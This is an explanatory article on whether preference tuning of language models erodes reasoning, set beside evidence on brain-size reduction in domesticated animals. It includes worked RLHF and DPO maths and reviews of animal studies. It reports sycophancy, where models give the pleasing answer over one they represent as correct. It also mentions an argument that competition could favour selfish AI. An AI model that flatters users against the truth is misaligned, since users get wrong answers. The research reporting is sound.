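# Does tuning AI models for agreeableness erode reasoning and independent problem solving?

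## How preference tuning works and what it could cost

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect judgements from people or another model about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model being trained to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This is a large part of why chatbots are polite and pleasant. But people like answers that are warm, confident or agree with them, as well as answers that are true, and training on their choices can strengthen all of these qualities at once.

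Researchers disagree about whether preference tuning reduces a model's reasoning ability, originality, willingness to disagree or the accuracy of its confidence. Animal domestication may be a parallel. Many domestic animals have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives, and at least one population that returned to the wild has regained part of the difference. Whether anything similar happens in a language model depends on how training changes it, and the core of that process is simple enough to work through by hand.

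### From predicting text to pleasing a rater

Training starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. A base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. In another of Lambert's examples, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, but then continues with text about senators, executive orders and plant-breeding conventions because it hasn't been trained to stop after the answer.

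Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model to predict good replies to example requests. Most later recipes descend from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage, with replies written by contractors. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million examples, mostly written by other models.

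Preference tuning comes next and works on whole answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of over 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise choices per prompt. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log odds that a person will prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal rewards mean that people are equally likely to choose either answer. A difference of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%.

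That number does not separate correctness from charm. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges the stress before giving similar advice. If raters consistently pick the warm reply, the reward model learns to give warm replies higher scores, and it may do so even when a correction would serve the user better.

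Preference tuning can reward traits other than agreeableness, and how much agreeableness it rewards depends on who the raters are and what the developer tells them. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT's response was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging came from their instructions, which had told raters to reward epistemic humility. The raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high for such a complex task, but that leaves plenty of room for personal taste.

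In the last stage, the model generates answers to new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores those answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning trains a model through rewards, without example answers to copy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

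### Refusals and checkable answers

Studies often compare a base model with a finished chatbot and attribute the whole difference to preference tuning, but the chatbot has usually also gone through at least two other kinds of training.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can use the same methods as tuning it for agreeableness, but it has a different aim. InstructGPT shows that a model can be tuned to be helpful without reliably learning to refuse. Its raters put helpfulness first during training, and the model mostly complied even when a request could lead to harm. Later training recipes combine the two aims. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The instruction-tuning data for the smaller reasoning model contains about 90,000 safety prompts among 2.27 million examples. If that model turned out worse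 than its base at something, the safety examples would be one of several possible causes.

The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks whose answers can be checked. It replaces the learned reward model with what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic rule-based verifier. The rule might check whether the final number matches the correct answer or whether the program passes its tests, so human preferences don't affect the reward.

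Olmo 3 goes through instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then RLVR, and the institute released a copy of the model after each stage, so researchers can trace a change to the stage where it appeared. Sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled at the preference stage and persisted through RLVR, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Comparing only the first and last models would not have shown at which stage the increase happened. Changes in the newest large models are harder to trace. Lambert describes recipes in which a lab trains separate specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then trains a single final model to absorb their skills. With such a recipe, there may be no clean way to compare the model before and after preference tuning.

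### The objective, with numbers

Reinforcement learning with nothing to restrain it goes wrong. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximising the reward alone unavoidably collapses the model into a degenerate distribution. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. In the standard form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also use, training looks for the model that maximises

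expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the answer probabilities have moved during tuning. It is the average of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. A large β keeps the model close to where it started, while a small β allows it to change more to increase reward.

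This problem has an exact solution:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Then exp(1/0.5) is about 7.39, so A's weight grows from 0.6 to 4.43 while B's stays at 0.4. Dividing each weight by their sum gives about 92% for A and 8% for B. A's share would be about 80% if β were 1 and over 99.99% if β were 0.1.

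A rose from 60% to 92% because raters preferred it, and it would have done so whether it was right or wrong. Anyone who treats the model's probabilities as confidence will now see much more of it, although tuning added no information about which answer is true. Two replies to the same question also differ less often, 15% of the time instead of 48%. The tuned model is more one-sided than the raters. A reward difference of 1 means that raters would choose B 27% of the time, but the model now gives B only about 8% of the time. If raters had preferred B by the same margin, B would have risen from 40% to 83% and overtaken A.

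The same mathematics applies to checkable answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of the reward differs. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a generation containing the correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, A rises from 60% to 92% only if A is correct, so the extra confidence is justified, but variety between the two answers shrinks just as much.

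Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, an answer with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that in the extreme case, as β approaches zero, all the probability gathers on the highest-reward answers among those the starting model could already give. In this account, tuning changes the probabilities of a model's existing answers without adding new ones.

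Real training differs from the formula in two ways. Practical algorithms only approximate the solution, and some drop the penalty altogether. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage does so. The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on customers' writing requests can therefore make the model worse at reading comprehension or translation, which the formula doesn't account for.

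Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum more directly. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared. In the example, 0.5 × ln(0.917/0.6) minus 0.5 × ln(0.083/0.4) gives the original reward difference of 1.

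DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers to train the model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The largest adjustments come from pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO takes less computation and is more stable than the reinforcement learning version. The sharpening in the example still applies because the target is the same.

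### What counts as a cost

An alignment tax is the ability a model loses when developers train it to behave as people want. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), the usual reference for the term, looked for the tax in a very light form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt of 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant. Small models generally did worse on language and coding tasks with the prompt, while large models did about as well with it as without it. Ouyang and colleagues then found a tax from preference tuning itself. InstructGPT scored below GPT-3, the model it came from, on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning stage removed most of the loss.

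A tuned model has to be compared with the same model before tuning, because different models also differ in size, data and much else. Human ratings can't replace this comparison. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which shows that the tuning worked but is little evidence of which model can do more.

A fair comparison also requires prompting the untuned model well. Raters chose the large InstructGPT over GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples, so some of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for some models. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, one of their main competitors, has no released base model. Even Olmo 3's base model is not a pure baseline, since its developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning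 in the later part of its pretraining.

An alignment tax can also be zero. In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) observes that researchers use the term loosely and proposes a geometric definition. If a model represents safety and some capability as two directions in its internal space, the tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. At 60 degrees, the rate is 0.25, and the model can achieve 87% of the largest possible safety gain without reducing the capability. The definition relies on a strong simplifying assumption about how models store concepts, and it concerns safety rather than agreeableness. Still, it makes clear that the size of a tax has to be measured, and that some capability gains may even improve safety.

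### Erased, suppressed or overridden

A lower score after tuning can mean three things. The model may have lost the ability and would have to learn it again. The ability may be suppressed, so that a different prompt or a little training brings it back. Or the model may be able to answer the question correctly as asked but give the pleasing answer instead because training rewarded it. In this last case the model has lost no ability, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

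Researchers can tell these explanations apart by testing what restores the right answer. If it returns as soon as the user's opinion is removed from the prompt, the model was pleasing the user. If a few worked examples or brief retraining restore it, the ability was suppressed. If retraining takes about as long as teaching a model that never had the ability, the ability was probably erased.

Developers intend some difference between what a model represents and what it outputs. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to represent the misconception but not to present it as true in half of its answers. Preference tuning is supposed to create this difference. If the raters hold the misconception themselves, tuning pushes the model towards presenting it as true, even when the model represents the correct answer.

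Researchers disagree about how common erasure is. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later stages mostly teach it format and style. If so, most losses should be suppression. The small amount of tuning in early recipes fits this view. Tuning the largest InstructGPT with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Lambert thinks the hypothesis fails for current frontier models, where reinforcement learning takes a large and growing share of the computation and teaches long chains of reasoning. Heavier training can teach a model more, and presumably it can also overwrite more of what the model learned earlier.

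There is direct evidence that tuning can suppress an ability a model still has, though it can also bring one out. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and tuning made them worse by an average of 0.34 on a standard scale of discrimination (d′) where zero is chance. On true and false statements, some containing a "not", several base models answered badly although their internal states distinguished true from false almost perfectly, and tuning corrected the answers. In the two models with a saved copy from each stage, the decline on the German texts came during instruction tuning, before any preference data was used.

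In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) also found that instruction tuning did the most damage. They trained seven models further on legal and medical material, and scored what each model could do under ideal prompting separately from what it did by default and how reliably it carried out instructions. DPO, a preference-tuning method, did less damage and sometimes recovered part of what had been lost. Those models were already assistants, so the result is only indirect evidence about the step from base model to assistant, but it is a reason not to assume that preference tuning is to blame.

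Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right, helps to distinguish an ability a model has lost from one it rarely uses. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time on each of two problems, and A is right on the first and B on the second. If tuning shifts the split to 92% and 8% on both problems, pass@1 stays at 50%, but pass@10 falls from almost 100% to about 78% because the model now rarely gives the right answer to the second problem. Olmo 3's coding scores, for example, are pass@1, so they would not show such a drop.

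Pass@k has its own weakness, because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gets at least one right answer in ten tries 94% of the time. The measure is informative only on problems where a wrong method rarely produces the right answer.

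## What domestication did to animal brains and problem solving

Domestic animals descend from wild ones that people kept and bred, usually choosing the calmer and more useful animals as parents. Many have relatively small brains, which biologists call the domestication effect. WGBH's *Wassup Sheep He Asked* (2014) calls domestic sheep "dim" for this reason, but concedes that laboratory rats outperform wild rats on some tests despite having smaller brains. A smaller brain therefore doesn't establish that an animal has weaker abilities, much as a lower score doesn't establish that a language model has lost an ability.

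### Measuring a brain against a body

Large animals usually have larger brains than small ones, so comparing raw brain volumes isn't enough. Dividing by body weight doesn't help much, because from smaller to larger animals, brain size increases more slowly than body weight. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* (Garamszegi and Kolm, 2024) lists a 10 kg basenji with a 55 ml brain and a 32 kg greyhound with a 103 ml brain. The greyhound is 3.2 times as heavy, but its brain is only 1.9 times as large. It has about 40% less brain per kilogram than the basenji, mostly because it is a bigger dog.

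Researchers usually deal with this by plotting many animals on logarithmic scales and fitting a straight line:

log(expected brain size) = a + b × log(body size)

The slope b is below 1 when brains grow more slowly than bodies. An animal's relative brain size is its distance above or below the line. In Garamszegi and Kolm's plot of canids (the dog family), dogs lie 0.101 below the line. The plot uses base-10 logarithms, so a dog's brain has 10^−0.101, or about 79%, of the volume expected for a canid of its weight.

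Breeders select many farm animals for muscle or fat, which complicates comparisons of relative brain size. Fattening a pig lowers its brain size relative to its body weight, even though the brain hasn't changed. To correct for this, some researchers subtract the weight of the internal organs or a fixed share of body weight. Others use a skull dimension instead, such as its length or the width of the foramen magnum, the opening through which the spinal cord passes.

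The choice of body-size measure can double the estimated reduction in brain size. In *The mammalian brain under domestication*, Balcarcel, Geiger and colleagues reviewed a century of this research, including the original German studies that later summaries often cite only second-hand. A 1970 study that corrected for body weight found that pigs' brains were 33.6% smaller than those of wild boars, and a 2017 study using whole body weight found a 41.4% reduction. A 1978 study that used skull length found 18.5%. The reductions of 30 to 40% that many accounts give for pigs may therefore be due in large part to the pigs' body weight.

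Estimates for several other mammals in the same review are lower than the highest pig figures:

| Animal | Reduction in relative brain size | Animals compared |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | about 26% (a rough estimate) | 17 domestic cats, 4 wildcats |
| Cattle | 25.6% | 317 domestic cattle, 13 aurochs |
| Sheep | 23.9% | 78 domestic sheep, 6 European wild sheep |
| Horses | 14–16% | 13 domestic horses, 10 Przewalski's horses |
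| Llamas | 15.4% | 9 llamas, 24 guanacos |
| Alpacas | 6.8% | 8 alpacas, 8 vicuñas |

Some of the wild samples are tiny. The cat estimate is based on four animals, at least one of them feral. However, Vetmeduni's *Domestication and its influence on brain volume in cats* (2022) describes newer research that also found smaller brains in domestic cats than in African wildcats.

The cattle figure comes from *Intensive human contact correlates with smaller brains* (2021), by Balcarcel and three colleagues. They estimated braincase volume from the outer dimensions of skulls from 71 breeds, corrected for body size using muzzle width, and compared the results with the aurochs, the extinct wild ox from which cattle descend. Bullfighting cattle, which are bred for aggression and have little contact with people, had much larger brains than dairy cattle, which are bred for docility and handled constantly.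 The Cattle Range's *Domesticated cows have significantly smaller brains than bullfighting cattle* (2021) quotes Balcarcel as saying that the reductions in brain size parallel both selection for docility and intensity of human contact.

This is better evidence than a comparison of wild and domestic animals, because both ends of the range are domestic cattle, but it is still a correlation. Dairy cattle differ from fighting bulls in milk yield, diet and build as well as temperament, and any of these could affect the brain or the muzzle it was measured against.

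### Were these the right wild animals?

No one can measure the wild ancestors of most domestic animals as they were when domestication began. Lord, Larson and Karlsson argue in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that many of the wild populations used in their place are invalid substitutes. Living wild populations are cousins of domestic animals, and some of the differences between them may be hundreds of thousands of years older than domestication. For example, the European wild sheep in the comparison above split from the closest wild relative of domestic sheep more than a million years ago. Przewalski's horse, long regarded as the last truly wild horse, turned out to descend from early domestic horses.

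Alpacas support the objection. They descend from vicuñas, but older studies compared them with guanacos. One of these studies, which pooled alpacas with llamas, reported a 17.6% reduction in brain size. When Balcarcel and other researchers compared alpacas with vicuñas in 2021, they found a reduction of only 6.8%.

If Przewalski's horses are feral, and feral animals tend to keep small brains, the gap between domestic horses and truly wild ones may be larger than 16%. But part of the measured gap could come from recent breeding. Lord and colleagues stress this possibility for all domestic species, since breeders have spent generations selecting modern breeds for meat, speed or appearance, which had nothing to do with becoming domestic. They also point out that researchers have rarely worked out how much two populations would differ after the same time apart without domestication.

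Balcarcel and colleagues accept that the percentages are approximations, but maintain that the evidence as a whole supports a reduction in brain size. If researchers had simply compared domestic animals with the wrong wild relatives, the wild animals should have had smaller brains about as often as larger ones, but the mammal studies overwhelmingly found larger brains in the wild animals. Some reduction is therefore likely in many species, but how large it was and when it happened remain unsettled.

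Better measurements have made the pig estimate smaller and less certain. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) used CT scans of 92 adult skulls from wild boars and pigs. Brains of mainland domestic pigs were 18% smaller than those of hunted wild boars, close to the 1978 estimate. But in pairwise tests, neither mainland domestic group (14 German pigs of traditional breeds and 6 Berkshires) differed significantly from the hunted boars.

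### Dogs and farm foxes

Dogs are the oldest domestic animals, and their brains are more than 24% smaller than those of wolves of comparable size. Garamszegi and Kolm asked whether a dog's brain size is unusual for a canid. They used the family tree and body weights of 25 canid species to predict how large a dog's brain should be, leaving dogs out of the calculation. They then checked whether the actual brain sizes of 11 ancient breeds, including huskies, salukis and basenjis, fell within the predicted range.

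Eight breeds did, but Akitas, Alaskan malamutes and chow chows fell below it. The clear outlier was the common raccoon dog, a wild canid whose brain was about 44% smaller than expected for its weight. It is the only canid that hibernates, and a large brain may be hard to sustain through a winter without food. So domestication does not seem to have shrunk dogs' brains more than natural selection can shrink a wild canid's. Dogs could still have smaller brains than wolves, since a brain can shrink by a quarter and stay within the range of such a varied family. Lord and colleagues dispute that difference, citing later work in which only giant breeds had relatively small brains and average-sized dogs did not differ significantly from modern wolves.

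Old skulls suggest that any reduction in dogs' brain size came late in domestication. Cucchi, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, compared 185 modern and 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs. Dogs from Western Europe about 5,000 years ago had brains 46% smaller than wolves', in the range of modern small terriers and toy breeds. Ice Age "protodogs", which some researchers consider early dogs, showed no reduction compared with wolves of their time. One from Goyet in Belgium, about 35,000 years old, even had a slightly larger brain for its size. If these animals were becoming dogs, living near people was not enough to shrink their brains.

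Later breeding has not always shrunk the brain further. *Brain–Behavior Differences in Premodern and Modern Lineages of Domestic Dogs* compared MRI scans of 72 dogs of modern breeds and 13 from older lineages. The modern breeds had a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles much complex processing, and a smaller amygdala, which is important for fear. Dogs' cortical measurements also predicted how trainable they were. Some domestic birds, including homing pigeons, also have parts of the brain that are larger than in wild strains, according to *The cerebellar anatomy of red junglefowl and white leghorn chickens*.

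The Russian farm-fox experiment is the most direct test of what selection for tameness does. Dmitry Belyaev and his successors bred roughly the tamest tenth of each generation, judged by how the foxes reacted to people. Within several generations, most of the fear and aggression had given way to friendly approaches. *Human Social Evolution* notes that the first foxes came from stock that farmers had already bred in captivity for about 50 years, so they were not fully wild.

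Researchers also bred a separate line for aggression towards people. *Neuromorphological changes following selection for tameness and aggression in the Russian farm-fox experiment* (Hecht et al., 2021) reports brain scans of 30 male foxes from the tame line, the aggressive line and ordinary farm stock. Both selected lines had more grey matter than the ordinary farm foxes, contrary to what we would expect if selecting for tameness shrinks the brain. The enlarged regions in the two lines overlapped heavily and included parts of the amygdala, the hippocampus (important for memory) and the prefrontal cortex.

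Because the baseline was farm foxes, the study doesn't show how any of these brains compare with those of wild foxes. Earlier farming might already have shrunk all three groups' brains. But selection for tameness didn't shrink them further, and selection for the opposite behaviour had a similar effect on size. Perhaps strong selection on any response to people enlarges some of the same regions.

### Puzzle boxes, mazes and birdsong

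Pohle and colleagues, whose mink study appears below, cite research on 39 species of mammalian carnivores in which those with larger brains tended to be better at technical problem solving. This comparison across species doesn't show that a domestic animal solves problems worse than its wild relative. To show that, researchers would have to test both animals on the same problem.

Udell (2015), in *When dogs look back*, gave ten pet dogs, ten shelter dogs and ten wolves that were used to people a puzzle box with food inside. Earlier experiments had often used boxes that no animal could open. Dogs tended to give up and look at a person, which researchers commonly interpreted as a clever request for help. An animal could open Udell's box without help, so looking at a person was no longer the only sensible response. Each animal had up to three chances: with a familiar person standing by neutrally,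 alone, and with the person encouraging it.

Wolves opened the box 80% of the time on average, while dogs did so 5% of the time. The wolves kept working at the box, while the dogs spent more time looking at the person. Encouragement made the dogs touch the box more, but their success rate rose only moderately. The difference is very large for such a small experiment, though it isn't clear that the dogs couldn't open the box. Many pet dogs have learned not to bite or tear at household objects, and an animal that barely tries provides little evidence of its ability. Udell suggested that dogs may have a general tendency to depend on people or defer to them.

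*Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task in the absence of humans* (Rao, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2018) tested dogs and wolves that staff had raised and kept in the same way. Even with no person there to defer to, the wolves spent longer than the dogs trying to get at food they couldn't reach. Rao and colleagues connect this to how the two animals live. Wolves hunt large prey and often fail, so persistence helps them, whereas dogs mostly scavenge around people. On this account, dogs work at an object less readily, which affects their success whether or not they also reason less well.

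Some evidence suggests that wolves and dogs also differ in reasoning. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* (Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues, 2017) compared 12 wolves, 14 dogs living in packs under the same conditions, and 12 pet dogs. The animals had to choose the container that held food. Sometimes a person pointed or looked at the right one, and sometimes the only clue was causal, such as the noise of food in a shaken container. Wolves did better than both groups of dogs with the causal clues. Living in a human home made no difference to the dogs' results, which suggests that the gap is inherited. All three groups did about equally well when a person showed them where the food was.

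Domestic guinea pigs have brains about 13% smaller, relative to body size, than those of wild cavies, their closest wild relatives. *Wild genius – domestic fool?* (Lewejohann et al., 2010) tested young animals of both kinds in a water maze, a pool with a hidden platform they had to find to get out of the water. Both kinds learned the task, but domestic guinea pigs of both sexes learned it faster. Only the domestic animals clearly remembered where the platform was, while the cavies searched in other ways.

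Fear can interfere with learning, which may put wild animals at a disadvantage in laboratory tests. A wild cavy that a person has just picked up and dropped into a pool is presumably more frightened than a guinea pig. This is less of a problem for wolves that grew up with people. Lewejohann and colleagues concluded that domestication had adapted guinea pigs to a human-made environment without a general decline in learning.

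A skill can also become more elaborate under domestication without anyone selecting for it. The Bengalese finch descends from the white-rumped munia, a small Asian bird that breeders in Japan have kept for about 250 years. They selected for white plumage and good parenting, but the males now sing more complex songs than wild munias, whose notes follow a fairly fixed order. Okanoya (2004), in *The Bengalese finch*, links the change to the safety of captivity. A wild male has to sing a song that females recognise as their own species' and avoid attracting predators. These pressures largely disappear in a cage, so songs can vary more and females' preference for complex songs can have more influence. Relaxing natural selection can therefore allow a behaviour to become more varied, although a more complex song isn't evidence of better problem solving.

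### Mink that escaped from fur farms

American mink offer an unusually good test of whether the domestication effect can reverse. People have farmed them for fur since the 1920s, and European farms imported them from North America. Some escaped and others were released, and by the end of the 1970s feral mink were living in Poland. Because the species is not native to Europe, these animals could not have regained wild traits by breeding with wild American mink.

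Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, measured 292 skulls: 35 from wild mink in the United States, 54 from Polish farm mink and 203 from feral mink in Poland. They used only animals that had died in November, because braincase size changes with the seasons in some related species. They filled each braincase with small steel beads to find its volume, then divided the volume by the cube of the skull's length. This measure is the same for skulls that have the same shape but different sizes.

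Relative braincase volume was 23.4% lower in farmed male mink than in wild males, and 29.4% lower in farmed females than in wild females. Feral males were only 6.7% below wild males, and feral females 8.2% below wild females, so feral mink had closed just over 70% of the gap. Pohle and colleagues call this reversal almost complete and report that it took more than 40 generations. Max Planck Society's *Feral genius* (2023) puts it within 50.

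But the brains of feral mink did not grow. Average braincase volume was practically the same in farm and feral males, and about 14% larger in both than in wild males. Fur farmers breed for size, and skulls averaged 73.9 mm long in farm males, 68.8 mm in feral males and 64.5 mm in wild males. Farm mink had small brains for their size because their bodies had grown more than their brains. Feral mink recovered their relative brain size because their bodies shrank while their brains stayed about the same size.

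Part of this may be an effect of the measure. Dividing braincase volume by the cube of skull length assumes that brain size is proportional to body size, but larger animals usually have smaller brains relative to their bodies. Among wild mink, males' skulls are about 13% longer than females' and their relative braincase volume is about 14% lower, a difference domestication can't explain. Changes in body size therefore probably account for some of the farm mink's shortfall and some of the feral mink's recovery. Still, feral mink kept their brain volume as they became smaller, which is consistent with selection for a capable brain in the wild.

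The samples also differed in age. Fur farms kill mink in their first year, while the other two groups included older animals. Pohle and colleagues argue that this would, if anything, hide the effect of farming, because in related species whose skulls change with the seasons, young adults have the largest braincases. Lord and colleagues object more fundamentally to earlier mink research, because they regard ranch mink as a wild population under artificial selection and not as true domestic animals. If they are right, the Polish mink had only a century of farming to undo, compared with thousands of years for sheep or pigs.

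Pohle and colleagues suspect that mink could recover their brain size because of Dehnel's phenomenon, an ability found among their relatives. Several shrews, moles and weasels shrink their skulls and brains for the winter and regrow them in spring. A species with such flexible brain growth might change its brain size over generations without losing whole brain regions, and farm mink do seem to have kept all of theirs. The idea is plausible but untested. Seasonal change happens within one animal's life, while the feral recovery took dozens of generations, so the first may not explain the second. No one has tested whether feral mink's brains work like those of wild mink, or whether feral mink solve problems better than farm mink.

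### Other feral animals

Most feral animals have kept their small brains. Balcarcel and colleagues cite a 1974 study of eight male feral pigs from the Galápagos Islands, whose relative brain size did not differ from that of European domestic pigs. Feral sheep on Mediterranean islands still have small brains after thousands of years, according to earlier work reviewed in the 2024 pig study. Researchers have reported the same for feral dogs, rodents, birds and fish.

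Cucchi and colleagues found that 18 feral pigs from Australia's Northern Territory had brains 14% smaller than those of wild boars. The researchers had expected brain size to recover in Australian pigs, whose ancestors arrived with European settlers and in later imports from Asia, because about 200 years of finding their own food in a difficult environment might have favoured larger brains. They think that drought and hunger instead made a small brain an advantage, and that the pigs' brains have shrunk even further since they went wild. This further shrinkage is uncertain, because the feral pigs did not differ significantly from any of the domestic breeds in the study.

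Sardinia's feral pigs have regained brain size but not their full sense of smell. Their brains are larger than those of the island's domestic pigs, with more densely packed neurons in the part that handles smell, but they lack some of the proteins that give wild boars such a fine sense of smell.

Dingoes are harder to interpret. A 2018 study found that they have larger brains than domestic dogs, contrary to earlier research. But their ancestors reached Australia thousands of years ago, before people created most modern breeds. Dingoes may never have lost as much brain volume as those breeds did, in which case their larger brains are not a recovery. The review by Balcarcel and colleagues also includes a 1958 report of brains about 15% larger in donkeys that had been feral for 50 years, but that report gave no sample size or method.

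### Why the brains shrank

At least part of the difference between wild and domestic brains is inherited. *The Australian dingo* describes a study of 45 wolves, 22 domestic dogs and 82 crosses between wolves and poodles. Wolf brains were about 30% heavier than poodle brains, and the brains of first-generation hybrids were in between. In the next generation, about 30% of the animals had brains like those of a pure wolf or a pure poodle. Breeders expect this mixture when parents pass on different versions of the same genes.

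Upbringing also affects brain size, but captivity doesn't always make brains smaller. *The endangered brain* cites smaller brains in captive guppies and steelhead trout, but no reduction in stripe-faced dunnarts (small Australian marsupials) after two to seven generations in captivity. *Endocranial volume increases across captive generations in the endangered Mexican wolf* (Siciliano-Martina, Michaud and colleagues, 2022) reported that captive wolves' braincases grew larger over the generations. Cucchi and colleagues raised 22 wild-born boars from the age of six months in either a large enclosure or a small stall. The typical brain was 6% larger than in hunted boars, rather than smaller as they had expected, though the difference was not statistically significant. Good food and regular contact with carers may have made up for the lack of space.

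The traditional explanation for the inherited part is relaxed selection. People do much of the work of feeding, breeding and protecting domestic animals, so those with smaller brains or duller senses survive and breed more often than they would in the wild. This fits the finding that parts of the brain involved in sight, hearing and smell shrank especially. If the explanation is right, brains should also recover in the wild, but many feral populations still have small brains. Selection may need more time in those species, or they may have lost the genetic variation it would act on.

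Brain tissue also uses a lot of energy. When researchers bred guppies for larger brains, the fish developed shorter guts, which suggests that enlarging one energy-intensive organ can shrink another. Breeders who select for fast growth, large litters or high milk yield may therefore favour animals whose brains use less energy. The Australian pigs fit a version of this idea, in which scarce food keeps brains small even after people stop feeding the animals. Berkshire pigs fit the energy explanation less well, because breeders selected them for meat, yet their brains were 12% larger than those of traditional breeds in Cucchi and colleagues' sample. That sample included only six Berkshires and the difference was not statistically significant, so it can't rule the explanation out.

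A third proposal is that by selecting calmer animals, people reduced the parts of the brain that produce fear and aggression. Researchers tested this by breeding red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, for either low or high fear of people. After ten generations, the least fearful birds had smaller brains for their body size, and the brainstem was especially reduced, according to BrainFacts' *Domesticating Chickens Shrunk Their Brains*. *Selection for reduced fear in red junglefowl changes brain composition* adds that their memory of frightening events changed too. The experiment supports a link between fear and brain composition, but relative brain size would also fall if the calmer birds had grown heavier. In the tame foxes, parts of the amygdala grew, so selection for tameness does not always shrink the brain regions involved in fear.

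Smaller brains could also be a side effect of tameness. Besides being calm, domestic mammals often have white patches, floppy ears and shorter snouts. One hypothesis traces all these traits to neural crest cells, which form early in the embryo and later produce pigment cells, parts of the skull and the glands behind the stress response. Selecting tame animals might favour those with fewer or less active neural crest cells, which would change their other traits too. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* argues that the genetic evidence for this is weaker than it looks, and that brain changes vary between domestic species. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes instead that people changed how animals compete for mates and reproduce, and that tameness is one of the results. If that is right, breeding for a friendly temperament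 may not have caused the reduction in brain size.

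## Whether the comparison between domestication and preference tuning holds

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. Recent writers usually reverse the roles, with people as the breeders and AI as the animal. Most of them ask whether AI will become dangerous and discuss lost abilities mainly as a side issue.

### Who has made the comparison

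The main scholarly treatment is *The Selfish Machine?*, in which the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argued that competition between AI companies amounts to natural selection and will therefore favour selfish systems. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants reproduce more than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has mostly produced meek, obedient animals, because people choose which dogs reproduce. People also decided to build and release GPT-4 and GPT-5, so by that standard AI is domesticated too.

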